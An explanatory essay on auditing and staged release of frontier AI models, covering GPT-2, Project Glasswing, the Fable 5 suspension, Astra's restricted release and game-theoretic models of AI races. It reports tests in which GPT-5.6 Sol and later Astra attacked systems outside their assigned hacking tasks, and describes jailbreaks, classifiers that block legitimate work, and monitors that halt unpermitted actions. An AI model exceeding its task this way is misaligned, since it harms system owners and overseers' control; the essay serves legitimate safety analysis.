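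Counting incidents can make audits look harmful. Anthropic found its break-ins by searching its past evaluation runs, whereas a company that never searched would have had nothing to report. A fair comparison requires looking equally hard for problems at audited and unaudited companies.

Severe incidents are also too rare for a simple trial. If 10% of unaudited releases led to a serious incident and audits halved that to 5%, researchers would need about 430 releases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The whole industry produces far fewer frontier models than that. The formula for the size of each group is 7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)]/(*p* − *q*)², where *p* and *q* are the two incident rates.

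A trial could instead assign audits to individual safeguards, such as misuse classifiers for different subjects, monitoring systems and test sandboxes. Every safeguard would get the developer's normal checks, and a randomly chosen half would also get an outside audit. After the developer made repairs, a separate team that did not know which safeguards had been audited would attack each one for the same number of hours. If serious flaws remained in 50% of the unaudited group and 25% of the audited group, about 55 safeguards in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Several developers would have to take part, and they would have to fix any flaws the attacking team found before relying on those safeguards.

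That design resembles the pollution experiment in Gujarat. It would show whether audits remove flaws, but not whether they prevent harm. To estimate the harm avoided, researchers would also need to know how often attackers or the models themselves exploit each type of flaw, and how much damage results. Developers hold most of that information in their incident records.

Until somebody runs such a trial, two audit teams working separately can at least estimate how many flaws they have missed. If one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10/6, or 20. The teams have found 16 different flaws between them, so about four remain. The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and that the teams do not tend to miss the same ones. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI models, and if the teams tend to find the same easy flaws, more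 will remain than the method estimates.

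## How to release a model in stages

Even a good audit misses some flaws, so a developer may also release the model in stages. It has to choose the first users, decide which functions they get and monitor what they do. It also needs a condition for moving to the next stage and a way to revoke access.

### The design choices

The first users should be people who can put the model's dangerous ability to good use. If the model is good at hacking, these are the people who maintain widely used software. A small group is also easier to keep secure. Suppose each account has a 0.1% chance per year of being taken over by an attacker. The chance that at least one is taken over within a year is about 5% with 50 accounts and over 99% with 5,000. Some trusted-access programmes, which give vetted users functions that the public can't have, are already that large. TestingCatalog reports that in April 2026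 OpenAI expanded its Trusted Access for Cyber programme from a pilot to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. A developer with that many trusted users should assume that an attacker will eventually take over an account.

A developer can withhold a function by adding a misuse classifier or by training the model to refuse. OpenAI does both, and its Daybreak programme removes these safeguards separately. According to *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the ordinary model without the system-level safeguards that screen cyber requests. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol trained to refuse less. OpenAI measured how often the model in each option completed advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting around a login system.

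| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialist model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer safeguards made almost no difference to these requests, because the model still refused them. Blue is meant for more routine work, such as reviewing code and responding to incidents. A developer can switch off an outer safeguard such as a classifier for one customer in a moment, but needs a second model to remove a trained refusal.

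Any such restriction will block some legitimate work. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. This extra margin helps against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), because a minor jailbreak then unlocks only something harmless, but it also blocks more honest users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models. Developers should therefore record wrongly blocked requests during the first stage as carefully as they record attacks.

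OpenAI monitors its trusted users by checking their identities, restricting what they may use the models for and requiring legal attestations. From September it also required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys, which make a stolen password much less useful. Anthropic keeps customer data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days so that staff can investigate jailbreaks. It says this policy causes real problems with customers, some of whom presumably don't want their data stored.

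Before the first step begins, the developer should write down the condition its safeguards must meet for the next step. The condition might require that an outside team has searched for a set number of hours without finding a jailbreak that works for many kinds of attack, and that the classifier blocks no more than a stated share of legitimate requests.

A developer that hosts its model should be ready to cut off one account, remove one function for everyone or shut the model down, and should keep an older model available so that customers have a replacement. Its contracts must also let it act quickly. OpenAI's 2019 agreement with research partners let either side end it on 30 days' notice, which would be far too slow for a model that could attack computers.

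None of this works for an open-weight model, because the developer can't monitor or shut down copies on other people's computers. Users can also train away any refusals. When the British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, its safeguards did not block exploit development, according to The Decoder. A developer that intends to publish weights can still stage the release by first offering the model through its own servers, then publishing the weights only if that goes well. It can also publish smaller versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

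### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. It released only the smallest of four versions because it feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or flood social media with abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the sequence of releases.

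| Date | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | A paper describing GPT-2 |
| May 2019 | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions and a simple detector of machine-written text |
| August 2019 | 774 million | A report on the first six months |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a stronger detector |

OpenAI could not reverse any of these steps because it published the weights each time. It used evidence from each smaller model to decide whether to release the next one.

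Four research groups studied GPT-2 as OpenAI's partners. Cornell University examined whether people believed its text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could detect GPT-2's output after someone had trained the model further. Partners reported to OpenAI every four weeks and had to send it any paper 30 days before submitting the paper to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

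Cornell researchers showed people the most readable of the news stories that GPT-2 had written. People found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, compared with around 75% for the two largest versions, which was statistically similar to the figure for real *New York Times* articles. A follow-up without hand-picking also found a smaller difference between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million ones. Most of the gain in credibility therefore came with the 774-million version, which OpenAI released in August, and the final release added comparatively little.

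The Middlebury group trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing and found that it quickly picked up the ideology of each. OpenAI's detection results were more encouraging. Its simple detector was 88% accurate on text from the smallest model and 74% on text from the largest, but a stronger detector reached about 95% on the largest. Half the texts in these tests were machine-written, which makes a detector look more useful than it would be where such text is rare. If only 1% of posts on a website were machine-written, a detector that was 95% accurate on both kinds of text would flag about five human posts for every machine-written one. Solaiman and colleagues therefore expected platforms to use other signals too, such as how many accounts share an internet address.

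OpenAI also watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical skill, but no direct misuse. It acknowledged that it could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. Criminals may also ignore a small model because it is not good enough, so the absence of misuse is weak evidence of what they would do with a larger one.

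Meanwhile, outsiders were building the largest version. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, described his attempt in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* around June. He had planned to publish the model but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University, who had no previous experience with language models, published theirs between OpenAI's August and November releases. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. They argued that so many people could replicate the model that withholding it offered little protection, and that researchers needed large models to detect machine-written text. OpenAI agreed that large models help detection but pointed out that releasing them also enables misuse.

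OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 for nine months, but the delay stopped offering protection once the Brown release made a full-size copy public. By November, when that copy had been available for some time, OpenAI had still seen no significant move towards misuse. That suggests the danger was smaller than OpenAI had feared, although its monitoring might have missed the worst users. The delay also gave researchers time to produce detectors and a body of research that would not have been ready if OpenAI had released the full model in February.

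### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview, which it initially released only to organisations that could use it to repair software. The programme, Project Glasswing, began on 7 April 2026 with about 50 partners. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Cisco and Cloudflare have taken part. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on, so that one repair would protect many people.

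The partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their first month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May. Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had fixed in their own software in total.

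Anthropic did publish figures for open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. It had used the model to scan more than 1,000 such projects.

| Stage reached by 22 May | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported them | 6,202 |
| People had checked them | 1,752 |
| They proved to be real flaws | 1,587 |
| They were real, and high or critical | 1,094 |
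| Anthropic had told the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers had repaired them | 75 |

Anthropic passed on some of the flaws in the last two rows without checking them, at the maintainers' request. Only 14% of the high- or critical-severity flaws that maintainers knew about had a fix. Across all severities, the share was 6% (97 of 1,596), according to a Cloud Security Alliance note.

About nine in ten of the flaws the model reported were real, though it often overstated their severity. The delay came afterwards, because someone has to reproduce each flaw, check whether a fix already exists and write to the maintainers, who then have to design a repair. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Companies repairing their own code moved much faster, and used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. These are Anthropic's own figures,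 and it had a reason to present the project favourably, but a company is unlikely to invent a low repair count to promote itself.

A sensible second stage would add people who can fix software flaws. On 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join, many of them vendors that maintain code for others. Anthropic also planned to move its support gradually from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting users to install the fixes.

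Propelex, a consultancy, mentions that a group of Discord users gained unauthorised access to the restricted preview. This is weak evidence on its own, but such breaches become more likely as a programme grows.

In its 2 June announcement, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a model this capable. Seven days later it took the next step and released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went only to trusted Glasswing partners, but it had much stronger safeguards. Anthropic had probably almost finished those safeguards by 2 June, since governments and private testers had been attacking them for weeks. But it had published no target for the safeguards to meet, so outsiders could not tell what had changed in a week. The lack of a published target also makes Anthropic's November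 pause on general releases hard to judge.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 had been available for three days when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to it and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, without details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it complied by switching both models off for everyone.

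The order was an export control from the Commerce Department. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known American use of such powers in this way. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work. Anthropic tested several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, and found they could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could also write the demonstration code.

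If Anthropic is right, the suspension did almost nothing to stop attackers, since they could have used another model. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and there was another reason for concern besides the Amazon technique, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the UK institute had also made early progress against the safeguards.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic's published commitments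 include giving government testers earlier access to models and their safeguards, and warning officials quickly about significant jailbreaks.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. Users now see a notice when Fable 5 blocks a request, and the request goes to the older Opus 4.8. The new classifier interrupts harmless coding more often than the old one did, so customers still face some disruption even though the suspension has ended.

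The case shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, though not necessarily from the right people. A company that may have to exclude users by country, employer or purpose should record that information before the release. It also needs to decide how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawal. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic is drafting a scale with four criteria:

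- how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could discover it

According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first. The draft includes a promise of immediate countermeasures for the most severe jailbreaks, but no score at which Anthropic would take a model offline.

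### GPT-6 Astra's restricted release

OpenAI released Astra in September and, as planned, limited its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, which Fortune (2026) described as a handful of partners. OpenAI published no criteria that the testers' experience had to meet before defenders in Daybreak Blue could also get access.

The public version depends on its safeguards, which OpenAI had strengthened. In tests with jailbreak prompts, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^10). OpenAI therefore adds classifiers outside the model and applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky.

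A monitor also checks whether Astra is acting without permission. If it stops a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API just stops. OpenAI warned that the monitor could interrupt legitimate work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, especially long tasks.

OpenAI justified releasing Astra partly on the grounds that it stayed within its instructions better than Sol. OpenAI had given both models very hard hacking tasks and left them an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But in the UK institute's later simulations, Astra often attacked software outside its task. OpenAI could have learned this before general release if it had made release conditional on the institute's results.

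### The window for defenders

A restricted release helps defenders for *T* − *R* days, where *T* is the number of days until attackers can get a model of similar ability and *R* is the number of days from the report of a flaw until users have installed the repair. If defenders report a flaw within that period, users can install the repair before attackers get such a model.

One possible measure of *T* is the UK institute's 32-step network attack. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. Digital Watch reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's end-to-end simulations, and by May its score on the network was also 3 out of 10. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, so Anthropic's lead on this test lasted 16 days. Ten attempts are too few to show that the models are equally capable, and attacking a network is different from finding unknown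 flaws in software. Still, unless OpenAI was exceptional, the result fits poorly with Anthropic's June forecast that many other companies would reach Mythos's level within 6 to 12 months.

GPT-5.5 came with its own safeguards, so its matching ability gives attackers only part of what they need. An open-weight model of the same ability would end the head start more clearly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. With a lag of four to seven months from 7 April, attackers would have an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between 7 August and 7 November.

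The lag may be longer for the hardest work. In the joint British and American evaluation, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at developing exploits. Those models may have been newer and stronger than Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April model, so the result does not show that Kimi K3 was still behind it.

Anthropic reports that maintainers took two weeks on average to repair a high- or critical-severity flaw, which gives an estimate of *R*. This estimate is probably too low, because the average can include only completed repairs, and in May most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported were still open. Users then have to install the repair. By convention, researchers disclose a flaw about 45 days after its repair appears, to give users time to update, or after 90 days if there is still no repair. The table uses these figures to show how long defenders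 have, from the start of the restricted release, to report a flaw.

| When attackers get a similar model | Repair written in 14 days, ignoring installation | Repair in 14 days, installation in 45 | Repair in 90 days, installation in 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 days (a rival's closed model, if its safeguards fail) | 2 days | Too late from the start | Too late from the start |
| 4 months (an open-weight model) | 108 days | 63 days | Too late from the start |
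| 7 months (an open-weight model) | 200 days | 155 days | 79 days |

If open-weight models lag by four months and repairs are quick, defenders have about two months to find and report flaws. That is useful for a company with its own security staff, but a volunteer who takes the full 90 days to make repairs gets no head start.

The table also treats each flaw separately, whereas maintainers work through a queue. Anthropic estimated that its open-source scan would eventually yield almost 3,900 genuine flaws of high or critical severity. If maintainers made all 75 repairs after 7 April, they averaged 1.7 a day until 22 May. To fix the rest by 7 August, they would have needed to average 49 a day, about 30 times as many. Even a deadline of 7 November would have required 22 or 23 a day. Anthropic expected repairs to speed up, and it may have missed some unannounced ones. But the required increase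 is so large that many of these flaws were probably still open when the window closed, unless the lag was much longer than AISI estimated.

Keeping the model restricted for longer would not solve this problem, because Anthropic does not control when others catch up. Anthropic can shorten *R* by sending a tested repair with each report, paying people to review repairs, and starting with the flaws that would harm the most people. Maintainers could also make updates install automatically, because a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was, and they may need only a weaker model to exploit it on computers that haven't been updated.

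### Large firms, marketing and computing capacity

Early access seems to favour large companies. Most of the first Glasswing partners had the staff to use a powerful model well, but few came from power, water or healthcare until the programme expanded in June. Hospitals outside the programme had to wait while some of the world's richest companies secured their systems.

Anthropic answers that a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. A hospital that runs Microsoft's software benefits when Microsoft fixes a flaw, but could do little with a report about code it does not control. This is a good answer for shared software, but it does not cover programs the hospital wrote itself or equipment it set up badly. Anthropic itself says that hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need advanced cyber tools.

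OpenAI favours wider access for trusted users. It argues in its cybersecurity plan that frontier cyber abilities are unlikely to stay with a few American companies for long, so defenders everywhere should get the tools soon. Through OpenAI's partner programme, approved security firms can build Daybreak models into their own products and services. A small business can benefit without applying for access itself, if it can afford the product. But each additional firm gives attackers another possible route to the model, so this approach depends heavily on how well the partners monitor their customers.

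Critics also suspect that developers call a model dangerous to advertise how powerful it is. When Amodei asked in June for the government to have the power to block releases, Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that people would accuse him of marketing through fear. The motive is plausible for OpenAI too, since, according to Fortune, the company regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. A restricted release lets a company show its best model to the customers it wants.

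Mozilla's repairs and the UK institute's tests indicate that Mythos Preview's abilities were real, which makes the marketing explanation less convincing. But a company can profit from a true warning, so its motive is little evidence of whether the restriction was useful. Repair counts are better evidence, and Anthropic could make them more convincing by letting an outsider verify them and by updating them regularly.

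A developer may also restrict a model because it lacks the computing power to serve everyone. This could partly explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic let most subscribers spend only half their weekly allowance on it for the first week, then charged for it separately. That looks like rationing, although it could also be ordinary pricing. Scarce computing power doesn't explain Astra's restrictions well, because OpenAI offered the model widely and restricted only certain functions. Refusing to write exploits saves little computing power when the same customers can use the model for everything else.

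## When holding back pays: a model of competing companies

A company that holds back a model is harmed by the delay, while its rivals share any gain in safety and may use the time to overtake it. Economists study such problems with simple games, in which each player's result depends on what the other does. The game below has two companies and shows which facts matter to the choice. Its payoffs are invented and are not estimates for the AI industry.

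### Two companies, two choices

Each company has a new model and must decide whether to hold or ship it without knowing what the other will do. In each cell of the table, the first number is company A's payoff and the second is company B's.

| | B holds | B ships |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A ships | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to hold, A gets 3 by holding and 4 by shipping, so it ships. If A expects B to ship, A gets 0 by holding and 2 by shipping, so it ships again. B reasons the same way. Both therefore ship and get 2 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had held. This happens even if neither company is reckless or misjudges the danger. A promise to hold doesn't help, because a company that believes its rival's promise still gains 1 by shipping.

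There is some evidence that real companies prefer mutual restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked if he would support a pause that all his competitors were certain to join, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered "I think so". Amodei said he would prefer it. The evidence is weak because these statements didn't commit either of them to anything. A company that thinks the danger is small may prefer a race to mutual restraint. That company faces no dilemma, because it would race even if it knew its rivals would hold back.

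### Adding a reward for holding

Suppose any company that holds gets an extra benefit *b*, perhaps because customers trust it more or good researchers want to work there. Holding is now worth 3 + *b* if the other company holds and *b* if it ships.

| Size of *b* | Best choice if the other holds | Best choice if the other ships | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Ship | Ship | Both ship |
| Between 1 and 2 | Hold | Ship | Both hold or both ship, depending on what each expects |
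| Above 2 | Hold | Hold | Both hold |

Raising *b* from 0 to 0.9 reduces what a company loses by holding back, but it doesn't change any company's decision. Evidence that customers care somewhat about safety therefore isn't evidence that more companies will hold back.

In the middle range, A's better choice depends on the probability *h* that it assigns to B holding. A expects 3*h* + *b* from holding and 4*h* + 2(1 − *h*) from shipping, so holding is better when *h* is greater than 2 − *b*. With *b* at 1.5, A holds if it thinks B is more likely than not to hold. With *b* at 1.2, A holds only if it is more than 80% sure that B will.

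### Penalties and what audits can add

The model can also replace the benefit with a penalty *p* for shipping, such as a fine or a lost government contract, which a company suffers only if it is caught. If the probability of being caught is *q*, the average penalty for shipping is *qp*. Mutual holding becomes stable when *qp* exceeds 1, and holding is always best when *qp* exceeds 2.

| Probability of detection | Penalty above which mutual holding is stable | Penalty above which holding is always best |
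|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

A good audit raises *q*, and can therefore have much of the effect of a heavy penalty. But if the penalty is zero, *qp* is zero even when the auditor catches everything. An audit can also fall short when the reward and penalty are both small. With *b* at 0.3 and *p* at 0.5, perfect detection brings *b* + *qp* to only 0.8, and both companies still ship.

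False alarms weaken the effect. If an auditor has probability *f* of wrongly accusing a company that held, the average difference in penalty between shipping and holding is only (*q* − *f*)*p*. With *q* at 0.8, increasing *f* from 0 to 0.3 raises the penalty needed to make mutual holding stable from 1.25 to 2.

Audits can also raise *h* by assuring each company that the other is holding back. This matters when the total incentive, *b* + *qp*, is between 1 and 2, because each company would then hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same. A confidential report to the audited company's board gives the rival no such assurance, so an auditor's right to publish may help more here than a little extra access.

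### Conditions for cooperation

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who then worked at OpenAI, set out five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Each condition corresponds to a number in the two-company game.

| Condition | What changes in the game |
|---|---|
| High trust | Each company thinks the other more likely to hold |
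| Shared upside | The payoff when both hold rises above 3 |
| Low exposure | The lone holder gets more than 0 |
| Low advantage | The lone shipper gets less than 4 |
| Shared downside | The payoff when both ship falls below 2 |

Raising the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 1.5 does not by itself change either company's choice, because shipping is still better whatever the other company does. Cutting the payoff for shipping alone from 4 to 2.5 is enough to make it stable for both companies to hold back, though each must be more than 80% sure that the other will. Compensating a cautious company for its losses can therefore fail where removing the advantage of shipping alone would succeed.

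Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which gain from reaching the market early, don't cut safety to the minimum. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers already make drug companies pay for much of the harm they cause. They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI, because customers can't easily judge a model's safety and much of the harm falls on other people. A catastrophe could also cost more than any company or insurer can pay.

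But they acknowledge that being first may not be worth much, because a later company can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If the later company benefits enough from this, the payoff for shipping alone is below 3 and the dilemma disappears.

### When companies meet again

The companies in the game choose only once, whereas real developers release models every few months and can respond to each other. Suppose the game repeats and each company values a payoff in the next round at a fraction *d* of the same payoff now. Both hold back until one ships, and from the round after the other notices, both ship in every round. The company that ships first gains 1 a round while it ships alone and loses 1 a round afterwards. If it ships alone for *L* rounds, it has no net gain as long as *d* to the power *L* is at least one half. With *d* at 0.9, holding back is still the better choice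 if the other company takes six rounds to notice, but not if it takes seven.

Here the rival's response acts as the penalty, so an audit can sustain restraint without a fine. The audit's speed matters, because even a thorough report is too late if it arrives after the seventh round. However, a rival that carries out its threat to respond starts the race that everyone wanted to avoid. The threat also fails if one release could decide the contest. Askell and colleagues point out that very rapid progress would make the problem more like a game that companies play once.

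Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out a fuller version. Two firms continually choose how fast to develop, from zero to a maximum speed of 1, while safety research advances at a steady speed *g*. When the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate, β, with its rival's. The result depends on the effective hazard, roughly the rate of disaster that a race from the safety line would bring:

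- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain lasting restraint.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and restraint are stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, restraint is stable and all-out racing isn't.

These match the three ranges of *b* in the simple game. With *g* at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up so that *g* is 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because a firm that limits its growth to the pace of safety research gives up less growth.

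Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm can hide its newest models for a fixed time. At moderate levels of danger, restraint lasts only if this time is short enough, because a firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead before its rival can respond. They give METR as an example of an embedded evaluator that could shorten this time. This supports auditing internal models more than auditing models just before release, when rivals are about to see them anyway.

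Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, gives a reason for caution about transparency. In its model, a firm that stops can't restart, and each firm is unsure whether its rival would ever stop. When trust is low, both race until disaster. When trust is moderate, detecting a rival's stop faster can at first make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. An auditor might reduce this problem by collecting both firms' commitments to stop and putting them into effect simultaneously.

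### More than two companies

Trust becomes harder to establish as the number of companies grows. If a company has nine rivals and each independently has a 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all nine do so is only 63%. An agreement that one defector can spoil therefore requires far more confidence in each member when it has many members than when it has two.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of a race among several teams. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. The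 enmity *e* measures how much teams mind losing to each other, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*. With *n* teams in the race, the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*). If that number is above 1, teams choose full safety. The table gives the probability of disaster with μ at 2, using this formula and the paper's formulas for the other two cases.

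| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Less enmity always reduces the danger. More teams usually increase it, but they can reduce it if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With μ at 10 and *e* at 1, going from two teams to five cuts the danger from 1.3% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

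Surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues find that a race is safest when teams know least about capabilities. This seems to conflict with Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which hidden capabilities make restraint harder. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues have each team choose its safety level only once, so a team can use information about its rivals only to decide how much risk to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can also respond when a rival speeds up, and the threat of that response discourages the rival from doing so. An auditor should therefore be more willing to publish whether a company is keeping to an agreed limit than how close it is to the leader. This gives some support to Anthropic's case for redacting technical detail from METR's report, but not to keeping the company's compliance secret.

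*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one company's restraint would achieve. In the model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. Each wants to finish early to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. When they race, each devotes 50% to this research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%.

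| Who holds back | Rivals' research share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 75% |
| One lab, which cuts research to 0.06% | 35% | 57% |
| All three, at 0.06% | – | 6% |

The lone lab gives up nearly all its research but achieves only 27% of the reduction that a common rule would bring. Its rivals slow down somewhat, though Gan shows that this depends on how large the prize is compared with what every surviving lab keeps. Requiring more safety work doesn't remove the problem either. If every lab must raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the labs raise their research share to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. Gan concludes that the White House accord won't slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. The accord also sets no penalties, so in the two-company game *p* would stay at zero however good the audits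 were.

Gan's assumption of 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The direction of the results stays the same when Gan lowers it to 25%, but below about 12% the model can't reproduce labs that choose to spend half their computing power on research. Gan also excludes income from customers from what the labs try to maximise. The model therefore can't show whether a careful lab would benefit from trust and sales, and the 27% is best read as an estimate for a world where it wouldn't.

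### How people play the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested 338 people in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, and moved forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

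The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but they found no difference between 60% and 90%. People's attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. In analyses the researchers had not planned in advance, the odds of a player choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after their opponent had done so, other things equal.

That finding suggests many people will match what a rival does, as companies do in the middle range of *b*. It supports using audits for assurance, although it comes from individuals playing for small stakes. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker, because the effect of a player's position in the race was statistically significant in one of the two fullest analyses (*p* = 0.048) but not in the other (*p* = 0.113).

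*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports similar races between AI models. How the models responded to being ahead or behind varied between models and didn't change steadily as the group grew from three players to five. Switching between equivalent descriptions of the game could also change how they played. These results are also exploratory, but they are a reason not to rely on AI models as stand-ins for companies in such experiments.

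### The race to the top

Amodei's case for Anthropic's existence amounts to a claim that *b* is large. In his September essay, he says the aim is to get AI companies to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". In his November essay, he explains how this is supposed to work. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down about the practice, and says those companies almost always become much more interested in it after a few people do so. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

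The incentive to hold can persist even when every company holds and none stands out. Suppose good recruits worth *t* leave a company that ships for one that holds, and nobody moves if both companies make the same choice. The lone shipper gets 4 − *t* and the lone holder gets *t*. Mutual holding is stable when *t* exceeds 1, and holding is always best when *t* exceeds 2, the same thresholds as for *b*. When both hold, neither gains recruits, but the prospect of losing them deters each from shipping. The argument is much weaker if the careful company's gains don't come at its rival's expense. A reward of 2.5 that goes only to a lone holder, and takes nothing from the shipper, leads to one company holding while the other ships.

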